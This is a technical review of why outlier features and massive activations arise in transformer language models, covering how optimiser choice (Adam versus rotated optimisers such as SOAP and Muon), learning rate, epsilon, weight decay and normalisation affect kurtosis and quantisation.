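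Outliers may depend on similarity that develops inside the network rather than similarity already present in the data. But whitening also changes which patterns are easy to learn, and He and colleagues leave the question open. The result suggests that the correlation of a network's inputs does not reliably predict outliers.

### Evidence from other models and research groups

He and colleagues also measured token correlation in public checkpoints of the Pythia models, which a different team had trained on different data, and found that the models were very close to rank collapse. They think this partly explains Pythia's large outliers. Pythia provides a check outside their own training setup, but it was also trained with Adam, so it doesn't test the link under a different kind of optimiser.

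*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) independently found high token similarity in four Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Gopalani and Hu gave each checkpoint 100 school science questions, had it generate eight tokens per question, and compared the last-layer vectors used to predict those tokens. The average cosine similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few training steps.

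In OLMo-2 7B, another open language model, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The early Pythia checkpoints often repeated a single token, such as a line break, which would make the vectors more similar than those for ordinary text.

Gopalani and Hu did not measure outliers, but *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found a sizeable number of outlier coordinates in Pythia-12B from step 3,000 onwards. If outliers became numerous at the same step in the smaller Pythia models, they did so long after last-layer tokens had become very similar. The models and texts differ, so this isn't strong evidence against the link, but it suggests that a brief early rise in similarity may not be enough to produce outliers.

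Gopalani and Hu also studied the cause of the early similarity in a small one-layer transformer that learned to add neighbouring numbers. Its token vectors were not especially similar before training. Their average cosine similarity reached about 0.95 early in training, while the model was still producing repetitive answers, and fell as the model learned which tokens to attend to. When they multiplied the attention to the correct tokens by ten from the start, the peak was only about 0.6. They report similar results with plain gradient descent, so Adam isn't necessary for tokens to become alike.

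The closest independent evidence on whether outliers and token correlation rise together comes from *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the mean-bias account. In Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio R, whose square is close to the average token correlation, generally increased during training, especially in the early and middle layers.

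Cao and colleagues also traced R through the steps inside a block. At an early checkpoint, both attention and feed-forward layers increased it. At a late checkpoint, most of the increase came from the feed-forward layers, while attention did more to change the direction of the mean. This suggests that tokens in a trained model are not similar just because attention averages them together.

This growth, together with the mean's increasing share of the largest activations, fits the link He and colleagues found. But Cao and colleagues did not track kurtosis, so their results don't show whether the columns became more unequal at the same time.

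A trained model can have a shared direction that does not line up with its outliers. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes such a direction in the middle layers of a language model. It is spread over many coordinates, and its cosine with the directions of the model's massive activations is at most 0.27. In other models with strong massive activations, the mean concentrates on the same coordinates as those activations. The link between outliers and token correlation may therefore vary in strength even between conventionally trained language models.

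None of these studies repeats He and colleagues' experiment by tracking kurtosis and token correlation together, layer by layer, through a training run. Hernández-Cano and colleagues followed kurtosis over much longer runs but did not report token correlation, and their paper shares an author with He and colleagues' paper. He and colleagues found the joint rise consistently across several language models, but the evidence for it still comes mostly from one group.

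## Which training settings control outliers, and why do large learning rates raise them?

Engineers can greatly reduce outlier features without changing the architecture or replacing Adam, either by lowering the learning rate or by raising ε, the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update. Weight decay probably helps too, although the evidence for it comes mostly from other measures. Results for dropout conflict, and batch size does not seem to determine whether outliers form.

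### Model size or training settings?

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) argued in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that training settings, more than model size, explain why quantisation harms some models more than others. Dettmers and colleagues had found that outliers became a serious problem in models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, which suggested that size caused them. But simple eight-bit quantisation badly damaged Meta's OPT-175B and did much less harm to BLOOM-176B, an open model of about the same size.

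Researchers trained 6-billion-parameter models on web text for up to 75,000 steps, varying the training settings but not the architecture. They converted the weights and activations to eight bits and measured the average relative drop in score on eight language tasks. The drop was 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001 and 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, also reduced the drop when weight decay was weak.

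Models trained in float16 also lost more than models trained in bfloat16, which has 16 bits too but covers a wider range. In one layer that Ahmadian and colleagues examined closely, the error from rounding the activations was 6.9 times as large in the float16 model. This may help explain the difference between OPT and BLOOM, since OPT's developers used float16 and BLOOM's used bfloat16.

Finally, they trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the settings that had worked best: a weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping, bfloat16 and no dropout. Converting it to eight bits lowered its scores on three of the tasks by 0.01%, compared with about 42% for OPT-66B.

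These results are good evidence that large models need not be hard to quantise, but weaker evidence about outlier features. Ahmadian and colleagues tried to count outlier coordinates using Dettmers and colleagues' threshold of 6, but this was too high for all of their models. Lower thresholds and other adjustments gave counts that did not clearly track the loss of accuracy from quantisation.

### Weight decay and dropout

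Some of the benefit of weight decay may come from its effect on the weights rather than on activation outliers. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that stronger weight decay also reduced the damage from GPTQ, which rounds only the weights and so avoids the direct rounding errors that activation outliers cause.

The evidence for massive activations is more direct. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The largest activation was 3,818 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 12,275 without any. McClendon and colleagues also found, in a much smaller model, that stronger weight decay lowers the peak. The main language-model experiments by He and colleagues all used a weight decay of 0.1, so they don't show how weight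 decay affects kurtosis.

Removing dropout from 125-million-parameter Pre-Norm models trained on books and Wikipedia raised their average kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7. Signal propagation theory predicts an increase, because dropout limits how similar tokens can become. However, Ahmadian and colleagues found that more dropout made their 6-billion-parameter models harder to quantise.

Both findings could be right, since one concerns kurtosis and the other accuracy after rounding. Dropout might make the columns more equal in size while making the network more sensitive to rounding in some other way. At 80%, the highest dropout rate that Ahmadian and colleagues tested, the model was poor even before quantisation, so that result is weak evidence about the rates engineers normally use.

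### Lowering the learning rate

He et al. found that lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced kurtosis in 130-million-parameter models trained on code, for every type and placement of normalisation they compared. The models learned about as fast as before. In a 1.2-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model trained on books, lowering the peak from 0.001 to 0.0006 also reduced kurtosis without slowing learning. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) found that the max-median ratio rose with the learning rate under all six optimisers they tested, so the effect isn't specific to Adam or to kurtosis.

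Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues point out that popular versions of AdamW multiply weight decay by the learning rate, so a lower learning rate also weakens the decay at each step. If weaker decay encourages outliers, this would have raised kurtosis when He and colleagues lowered the learning rate. Kurtosis fell, so weight decay is unlikely to explain their result.

A higher learning rate can, however, make weights easier to quantise. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and rounded their weights to three or four bits. Two models with peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached a similar loss, but rounding degraded the one with the higher rate less. The researchers suggest that higher rates lead to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights do less harm. Lowering the rate may therefore make activations easier to round but weights harder to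 round.

### Raising Adam's ε

Under Adam's update rule, a weight with a steady positive gradient g moves at each step by

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{g+\epsilon}$$

With Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁶ moves by 0.99η, where η is the learning rate. It moves by 0.09η when ε is 10⁻⁵, and by only 0.003η when ε is 3 × 10⁻⁴. A weight with a gradient of 0.01 still moves by 0.97η at the highest of these settings. A larger ε therefore slows the weights with small gradients most, which makes Adam less adaptive.

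He and colleagues found that kurtosis, averaged over three seeds, fell steadily as they raised ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ in their 130-million-parameter models. Changing ε made less difference below 10⁻⁶. Learning did not slow noticeably until ε reached 3 × 10⁻⁴. They saw a broadly similar pattern in their feed-forward CIFAR-10 image classifier, which learned fastest with an ε of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵.

The trade-off was worse in a 7-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model trained on 6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cut the model's peak kurtosis from over 600 to below 10 but made learning significantly slower.

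One possible reason is that each weight in a larger model has a smaller gradient. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 130 million weights, each weight gets about 0.00009. With 7 billion weights, each gets about 0.00001, which is close to the ε in this experiment. An ε that is safe in a small model could therefore slow the training of much of a larger one.

Raising ε also shortens the average step, so these experiments can't separate the effect of making Adam less adaptive from the effect of lowering the learning rate.

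### Schedules, batch size and β₂

Some schedules hold the learning rate at its peak for most of training and lower it only near the end. He et al. used one that warmed up for 5% of the steps and decayed over the last 20%. They report that it increased kurtosis under Adam and AdaFactor, as their learning rate results would suggest. But the run also used a batch of 4,096 sequences instead of the usual 32, so the schedule may not account for all of the increase.

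In models trained on a billion tokens, Adam and AdaFactor produced much higher kurtosis than their rotated versions at each of several batch sizes. The choice of optimiser therefore mattered more for outliers than batch size did, even though smaller batches meant more updates for the same amount of text.

Batch size can affect the weights more than the learning rate does. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with 4 million to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. They measured Roy and Vetterli's effective rank for the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's token vectors into a score for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Small batches and weak weight decay lowered this rank, while the learning rate hardly changed it.

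The rank of the vectors entering the matrix varied much less than the rank of the matrix itself. Kulkarni and colleagues did not measure outlier features, but their results are a reason not to infer the state of the activations from the rank of a weight matrix.

β₂ controls how quickly old squared gradients fade from Adam's running average. At 0.95, the average covers roughly the last 20 steps, and at 0.999 roughly the last 1,000. Outlier features appeared with both values in experiments by He and colleagues, so the usual choice of 0.999 is not what causes them. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, the largest activation was 2,832 with a β₂ of 0.9, 3,818 with 0.95 and 1,855 with 0.999. The highest value also worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7.

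### How one update changes kurtosis

To explain the effect of the learning rate, He and colleagues broke down the change in kurtosis at each training step. Suppose a weight update changes the activation matrix from X to X + Δ. For a single column, let a be the mean square of its values over the tokens, b the mean of each value times its change, and c the mean square of the changes. The update changes the column's mean square from a to a + 2b + c.

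The numerator of kurtosis, the fourth moment, is the average over columns of the squared mean square. One column's contribution to it changes by

$$(a+2b+c)^2-a^2=4ab+(2ac+4b^2)+4bc+c^2$$

Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles Δ, which doubles b and quadruples c. The first-order term, 4ab, is therefore proportional to the learning rate. It can be positive or negative, depending on whether the update reinforces the column's existing values. The second-order term, 2ac + 4b², grows with the square of the learning rate and is never negative. The last two terms are third and fourth order and usually small.

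A coordinate that has the value 3 on every token contributes 3⁴, or 81, to the fourth moment. The table shows what happens if an update moves the value up or down by 0.1.

| New value | First-order term | Second-order term | Higher-order terms | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 10.80 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 11.35 |
| 2.9 | −10.80 | 0.54 | −0.01 | −10.27 |

If the two moves are equally likely, the first-order terms cancel on average, while the second-order terms accumulate. Ten random steps of 0.1 would add about 5.4 to the fourth moment on average. Halving the step size to 0.05 cuts the second-order term to 0.135 per step, so 20 steps, whose sizes add up to the same total, would add about 2.7. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the second-order growth.

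In their main experiments, He and colleagues lowered the learning rate without adding steps to compensate. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduces each first-order term to about 30% of its size and each second-order term to about 9%. Either reduction could lower kurtosis, so the experiments don't show which one matters.

The same arithmetic applies to learning rate schedules. Suppose one schedule warms up over the first 5% of training and then declines linearly to zero, while another has the same warm-up and peak but stays at the peak until the last 20% of training, when it declines linearly to zero. The second schedule's average learning rate is 1.75 times as high, but its average squared learning rate is 2.5 times as high. Holding the rate at its peak should therefore increase second-order growth more than first-order growth.

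### Similar tokens and the second-order term

The second-order term also depends on how similar the tokens are. Its second part, 4b², is large when an update changes a column in proportion to its existing values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, b² is at most ac, so the term lies between 2ac and 6ac. It reaches 6ac if the column has the same value on every token and the update changes them all equally, as in the example. If the changes are unrelated to the existing values across tokens, b is near zero and the term is about 2ac. Similar tokens can therefore triple the second-order growth from updates of the same size.

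A growing fourth moment doesn't guarantee a growing kurtosis, since growth shared by all the columns leaves kurtosis unchanged.

Random steps can make the columns unequal if all the tokens move together. Suppose every coordinate starts at 1 on all tokens and then takes independent random steps, with a total variance of v. In a wide layer, kurtosis becomes approximately

$$\frac{1+6v+3v^2}{(1+v)^2}$$

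This kurtosis is 2.5 when v is 1 and can never exceed 3, no matter how many steps are taken. A shared vector in a random direction has the same upper limit. For kurtosis to reach the hundreds, some columns must receive much larger or more consistent updates than others, and we can't tell from the expansion alone which columns these are or why.

### The effect of momentum

He et al. measured these terms in 130-million-parameter models trained on code, at the input to the second of six attention sub-blocks. They first switched off momentum, the part of Adam that averages recent gradients, to separate the effects of individual steps.

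In the standard Pre-Norm model, the second-order term dominated and drove the rise in the fourth moment. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, and switching to the rotated optimiser SOAP each reduced this term and slowed the growth of kurtosis.

The Outlier Protected model also accumulated a fairly large second-order term, but this wasn't enough to produce severe outliers. Negative first-order changes offset the term, and the average squared activation grew a lot, which raised the denominator of kurtosis. As a result, kurtosis rose less than in the Pre-Norm model.

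With momentum restored to its usual 0.9, the first-order term dominated in the Pre-Norm model instead. This is an important limitation because transformers are normally trained with momentum.

In the one-coordinate example, the balance between the first- and second-order terms depends on the step size, even when the outcome is the same. Moving the value from 3 to 4 raises its fourth power by 175. In one jump, the first-order term accounts for 108 of this and the second-order term for 54. In ten steps of 0.1, the first-order terms add up to about 168 and the second-order terms to about 7. Momentum can have a similar effect by spreading the influence of each gradient over many steps in similar directions.

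The share of growth in the second-order term therefore depends partly on how training divides a movement into steps, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the kurtosis came from large steps. A better test would keep momentum on, halve the learning rate and double the number of steps. Kurtosis should end up about the same if outliers came from steady movement in one direction, and lower if they came from noisy steps that reinforce each other only by chance.

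The link between learning rate and kurtosis doesn't depend on this explanation, because He and colleagues' main experiments used ordinary Adam with momentum.

### Massive activations peak at a middle learning rate

Sun and colleagues tested five learning rates in their 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the largest activation and the perplexity at each peak rate.

| Peak learning rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
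|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 1,447 | 11.8 |
| 0.00015 | 2,251 | 10.7 |
| 0.0003 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 0.0006 | 3,773 | 10.0 |
| 0.0012 | 2,723 | 10.2 |

The largest activation grew with the learning rate at first, levelled off between 0.0003 and 0.0006, and then fell, so not every kind of outlier keeps growing as the learning rate rises.

But this sweep measured the raw size of massive activations, and kurtosis could behave differently in the same models. A higher learning rate could shrink the largest entry of the activation matrix while making a few columns larger relative to the rest.

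The two measures can differ even more after normalisation, where He and colleagues measured kurtosis in their 1.2-billion-parameter models. With 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm without learned scaling caps every value at 64, so massive activations of 1,447 and 3,818 would both be reduced to 64 or less. If only one token in a sequence of 4,096 had such a value, the kurtosis of a layer with otherwise even activations would still be about 1.00.

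In the unnormalised residual stream, however, one massive activation can dominate kurtosis. The sweep therefore doesn't contradict He and colleagues' findings on outlier features, but it shows that their advice to lower the learning rate may not carry over to massive activations, since lowering it from 0.0012 to 0.0006 would have made the largest activation bigger.

The sweep is also limited evidence about massive activations. The model with the lowest rate had learned much less than the others, as its perplexity shows, so its smaller activations may partly reflect slower progress. At the high end, weight decay may explain some of the fall. If the training code multiplied weight decay by the learning rate, as popular versions of AdamW do, weight decay shrank the weights 16 times as strongly per step at the highest rate as at the lowest. Each learning rate has only one result, so the small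 difference between 3,818 and 3,773 could easily be chance.

Two further results make it harder to attribute massive activations to the accumulated effect of large steps. When Sun and colleagues held the learning rate at 0.0003 instead of decaying it to a tenth of that, the largest activation in their models fell from 3,818 to 2,870. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens lowered it to 1,848 and improved perplexity to 9.5.

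## Why does Adam produce outliers when rotated optimisers do not?

Adam keeps a separate step size for every weight, so its updates depend on the coordinates that describe the network, unlike those of gradient descent and rotated optimisers. When researchers replaced Adam with one of these methods, outlier features usually shrank or disappeared. In one comparison, this happened even though the tokens became more alike. But other parts of a network, such as the learned scales in normalisation layers, can also act on individual coordinates, so changing the optimiser isn't always enough to remove outliers.

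### A stream with no preferred coordinates

It is surprising that outliers sit on particular coordinates, because almost nothing in a transformer depends on which coordinate is which. Every sub-block reads the residual stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. Let R be a rotation of the d coordinates. Suppose we replace each token's vector x with xR, each reading matrix W with RᵀW, and each writing matrix W with WR. The reading step then gives

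$$(xR)(R^\top W)=xW$$

The result is the same as before, so the rotated network makes the same predictions. Activation functions such as ReLU act on individual numbers, but only inside a sub-block, after the reading matrix has mixed the coordinates.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) concluded from this argument that a large feature should be spread across all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each, or about 3% in their 1,280-coordinate model.

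LayerNorm breaks the symmetry. Its learned scale γ acts on each coordinate separately, and subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. An RMSNorm with a single learned scale for the whole vector has neither effect.

Gradient descent can't break the symmetry either. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove that if one rotates the starting weights and the loss function together, gradient descent follows the rotated path. Random normal weights make every rotation of the starting network equally likely, so every rotation of the trained network is equally likely too. Averaging kurtosis over all rotations of the residual stream gives

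$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Kurt}(X)]=\frac{d}{d+2}\Big(1+\frac{2}{\mathrm{PR}}\Big)$$

where PR is the participation ratio without removing the mean. In a wide layer, this average lies between about 1 and 3. Gradient descent could therefore make all the tokens alike, but without help from some other part of the network it would not be expected to produce a kurtosis in the hundreds.

### A two-weight example

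Suppose the loss has a steady gradient of 10 for one weight and 1 for another. Gradient descent moves the weights by 10η and η, while Adam moves both by about η.

If we describe the same two weights along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient's components are about 7.8 and −6.4. Gradient descent's steps are proportional to these components, so converting the steps back to the original axes gives 10η and η again. Adam moves by η along one new axis and −η along the other, which converts back to 1.41η and 0.

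| Optimiser | Steps using the original axes | Steps using the rotated axes, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 10η and η | 10η and η |
| Adam | η and η | 1.41η and 0 |

(The table leaves out the minus sign that makes each step go downhill.) Adam trains both weights equally fast with the original axes, but doesn't train the second weight at all with the rotated axes.

The example shows that Adam's updates depend on the axes, but it doesn't explain why they would make a few coordinates much larger than the rest. With steady gradients, Adam would instead move every coordinate of a shared vector by the same amount, giving a kurtosis of 1.

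Real gradients are noisy, and noise makes Adam's steps unequal. If a gradient has mean m and standard deviation s, the average step is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+s^2}}$$

When the mean m of a weight's gradient equals its standard deviation s, Adam moves the weight by 0.71η per step on average, where η is the learning rate. When m is a tenth of s, the average step is 0.10η. Adam could therefore enlarge coordinates whose gradients keep the same sign, even if those gradients are small. This could plausibly produce outliers, but the experiments below show only that the choice of optimiser matters, not that this is the reason.

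### Outliers follow the axes of the weights

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates. Because a single large value was enough for a coordinate to be counted, the count may include massive activations.

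Kurtosis across the entries of each token's vector, averaged over tokens, is about 3 for vectors in random directions. The model's activations scored far higher, but randomly rotating them brought the score to almost exactly 3, so the large values depended on the axes.

Elhage and colleagues then tested two explanations other than the optimiser. They replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that had a single learned scale. The new model performed just as well, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

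The evidence was also against the other explanation, that outliers help with numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Randomly rotating the trained model, however, changed its loss by only a tiny amount, much less than changing the random seed did.

The most informative experiments used rotations during training. In one model, Elhage and colleagues applied the same fixed random rotation whenever a sub-block read from or wrote to the residual stream, so the stream and the weights used different coordinates. The outliers disappeared from the stream, where kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But when the activations were rotated into the weights' coordinates, they still had outliers about as extreme as those in an ordinary model.

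In another model, every read and write had its own random rotation. Kurtosis in the stream was again about 3, and this time the inputs to the feed-forward layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. This suggests that each layer contributes a little to the outliers, and that they become large only when many layers share the same axes.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, which is good evidence that transformers don't need large values on particular coordinates. It is weaker evidence that they don't need a large shared vector, since such a vector could still be spread over many coordinates.

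Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the strongest remaining operation they knew of that depended on the axes. They reached this conclusion by ruling out alternatives, without changing the optimiser.

### Replacing Adam with gradient descent

A later experiment made that change in a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of computer-generated children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 by the end of training with Adam, but stayed near 0, the value for a normal distribution, with gradient descent plus momentum.

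Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Matching the loss matters because a model that had learned less might have had fewer outliers for that reason alone. The result is strong evidence about this small model, but it doesn't show how Adam creates the outliers.

*From Attention to Activation* reports a similar comparison in 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained on web text. All the models in the table used an RMSNorm with a single learned scale and a modified attention function called softmax-1. Ordinary softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to 1, but softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, so all of a token's weights can be small. Kurtosis is defined here so that normal data gives about 3.

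| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp scales each weight's gradient as Adam does, but without momentum. It still produced high kurtosis, so momentum isn't necessary for outliers, although it may make them worse. Gradient descent with momentum had low kurtosis and the best perplexity in the table, though it trained for eight times as long as Adam. Its lack of outliers was therefore not a sign of poor learning.

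He et al. avoided this difference in training time by using their six-layer feed-forward image classifier, which learned about equally fast with gradient descent and Adam. Kurtosis was always higher with Adam. With gradient descent, it fell during training, even though the network had Pre-Norm layers.

### Adam on random axes

OrthoAdam, the last optimiser in the table, tests whether Adam can keep its speed without favouring the network's coordinates. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors, for each of the network's parameter arrays. Each training step then has four parts:

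1. Compute the gradient g in the ordinary way and rotate it to get ḡ = Qg.
2. Update Adam's two running averages using ḡ and its squared entries, and apply the usual correction for the first few steps.
3. Divide the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, plus ε, to get a step in the rotated coordinates.
4. Multiply this step by Qᵀ to rotate it back, then apply it to the weights at the current learning rate.

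The network itself contains no rotations, so inference requires no extra computation. OrthoAdam still depends on axes, but they are random and differ between weight matrices. In this respect it resembles Elhage and colleagues' model with independent rotations.

Part of the motivation for OrthoAdam was that, in models with outliers, the largest weights were those that wrote to the outlier coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* infers that Adam must have given these weights larger updates than others. This inference is reasonable, but a record of the updates during training would be more direct evidence.

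OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis to 3.0 at almost the same perplexity as Adam, but only when combined with softmax-1 and normalisation that had no separate learned scale for each coordinate. Without softmax-1, kurtosis was 323. With the separate scales, it was 381 under RMSNorm and 188 under LayerNorm.

A separate set of longer runs shows which tokens each change affected. The table gives kurtosis in 130-million-parameter models, averaged over layers.

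| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam mainly reduced kurtosis on later tokens, while softmax-1 reduced it on the first token. This fits the distinction between outlier features and massive activations, which often occur at the first token. It also suggests that the kurtosis of 323 in the shorter run came mostly from the first token.

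In Llama 2, removing the outliers required both OrthoAdam and softmax-1, which does not fit neatly with the paper's treatment of outliers and excessive attention to the first token as separate problems. OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect on either group of tokens, but adding it to softmax-1 reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 181.2 to 6.9. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together lowered kurtosis on later tokens from 351.9 to 3.0, with no loss in perplexity.

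### Similar tokens without outliers

SOAP and Shampoo use axes computed from the gradients instead of random ones. For a weight matrix with gradient G, Shampoo keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG. The eigenvectors of these averages are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strong the gradient has been along each. SOAP rotates the gradient onto these directions, runs Adam there and rotates the step back. Shampoo is closely related to running AdaFactor along the same directions.

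Rotating the residual stream also rotates these directions, so neither method should favour particular coordinates. This fits the much lower kurtosis that He and colleagues found with the rotated versions of AdamW and AdaFactor, in models whose normalisation layers had no learned scales.

They also trained 125-million-parameter models on books and Wikipedia with Adam and SOAP, at the same peak learning rate. Gated attention lets an attention head reduce its own output.

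| Architecture | Kurtosis, Adam | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, Adam | Perplexity, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 |
| Pre-Norm with gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 |

SOAP improved both measures in every architecture. Only the Outlier Protected model, which has no normalisation layers acting on the residual stream, had kurtosis within the range of 1 to 3 expected when nothing favours particular coordinates. The learned scales and biases in the other models' LayerNorms may explain some of their remaining kurtosis.

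SOAP and Shampoo reduced outliers even though tokens were more alike with these rotated optimisers than with AdamW and AdaFactor. So they didn't reduce outliers by keeping tokens distinct, which would have supported the signal propagation account. This result is the most important limit on the account, because it means poor signal propagation doesn't by itself lead to outlier features.

The trace identity explains how both results can be true. For token vectors of equal length in a long sequence, the average squared correlation between pairs of tokens equals the kurtosis divided by the number of coordinates, d, plus a term for the correlations between coordinates. The numbers below are invented to show how the total could divide between these two terms in a layer with 768 coordinates.

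| Optimiser | Root-mean-square token correlation | Total | Kurtosis | Kurtosis ÷ 768 | Coordinate correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.6 | 0.36 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Rotated | 0.8 | 0.64 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

The rotated optimiser has the larger total, but nearly all of it comes from coordinates that are large together. He and colleagues observed this pattern in all six layers. With SOAP and Shampoo, the curves for coordinate correlations and token correlations were almost identical, so kurtosis contributed little to the total. With AdamW and AdaFactor, the curves were clearly separated because kurtosis was higher.

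A shared vector spread over many coordinates is enough to produce these coordinate correlations, even if the coordinates don't vary from token to token. In matrix C, for example, every token was (1, 1). Under a diagonal optimiser, more of the shared vector ends up in a few coordinates.

Despite the high token correlation, both rotated optimisers reduced the training loss faster per step than their diagonal versions. A model can therefore train well even when its signal propagation is "poor" in the technical sense.

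The evidence comes from small models trained on code, and He and colleagues could not predict how the total would divide between kurtosis and coordinate correlations.

### Muon and Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Muon needs less computation and also avoids a separate step size for each weight. The running average of a weight matrix's gradient can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. Muon replaces these values with 1, leaving UVᵀ as the direction of the update. Singular values of 10 and 0.1 would both become 1, making the update equally strong in both directions. Muon approximates UVᵀ with an iterative method that doesn't compute U and V separately.

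Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with two changes to the architecture. They used an RMSNorm with a single learned scale, and they added a learned matrix after the embedding layer (which turns each token into its first vector) and another before the unembedding layer.

They added these matrices because they still trained the embeddings with Adam. Using Muon for the embeddings too slowed training by a further 6%, and Muon's developers had found that Adam worked better for embeddings. The matrices mix the coordinates, so an outlier that Adam creates in an embedding need not stay on one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, engineers can multiply the matrices into the neighbouring layers, so the finished model has an ordinary structure.

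The table gives results for 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. In rows that mention only Muon, the embeddings still used Adam.

| Model | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon and single-scale RMSNorm | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon and embedding matrices | 703.23 | 12.3 |
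| Muon and both architectural changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Switching to Muon but keeping Adam for the embeddings lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using Muon for the embeddings as well lowered it by 80%. Embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so outliers that arise there can affect every later layer. But excess kurtosis was still 361 without Adam-trained embeddings, so changing the optimiser was not enough to eliminate outliers.

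The single-scale RMSNorm made a larger difference than the embedding matrices, but only the full combination removed the outliers. Park and colleagues think that outliers spread through the network once they form anywhere. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that several parts of the network favour particular coordinates and each can produce outliers on its own.

Two missing combinations would help separate these explanations. Using Muon everywhere with a single-scale RMSNorm would remove both known sources without the embedding matrices. Using Adam everywhere with both architectural changes would show how much Muon contributes to the result. Earlier experiments suggest Adam would still produce outliers, since both Elhage and colleagues and *From Attention to Activation* found them in Adam-trained models with a single-scale norm.

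Park and colleagues also used the full combination to train a model of the same size, 1.4 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. They report that it remained free of outlier features throughout. The excess kurtosis of 0.04 comes from the shorter, 100-billion-token run.

They also searched for massive activations, using a threshold of six standard deviations from the mean. Adam-trained models had massive activations on punctuation and similar tokens, but the model trained with the full combination had none in any component examined. Its attention heads still focused heavily on the first tokens, a pattern called an attention sink. Attention sinks therefore don't require massive activations, although massive activations may be one way for a network to create them.

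Park and colleagues did not test models with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters, so these results don't establish whether much larger models trained with Muon have outliers. Their ablations give no reason to assume that Muon alone would prevent outliers at that size. A large model that uses Muon for most weights but keeps Adam-trained embeddings and ordinary RMSNorm would resemble the model in the table with an excess kurtosis of 1,575.

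### The cost of rotation

Rotated optimisers run more slowly than Adam, and some need more memory. On a cluster of Google TPUs, Park and colleagues estimated that Shampoo processed tokens at 75.5% of Adam's speed and needed about three times as much memory. Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed and used a third less memory than Adam, because it doesn't store an average squared gradient for every weight.

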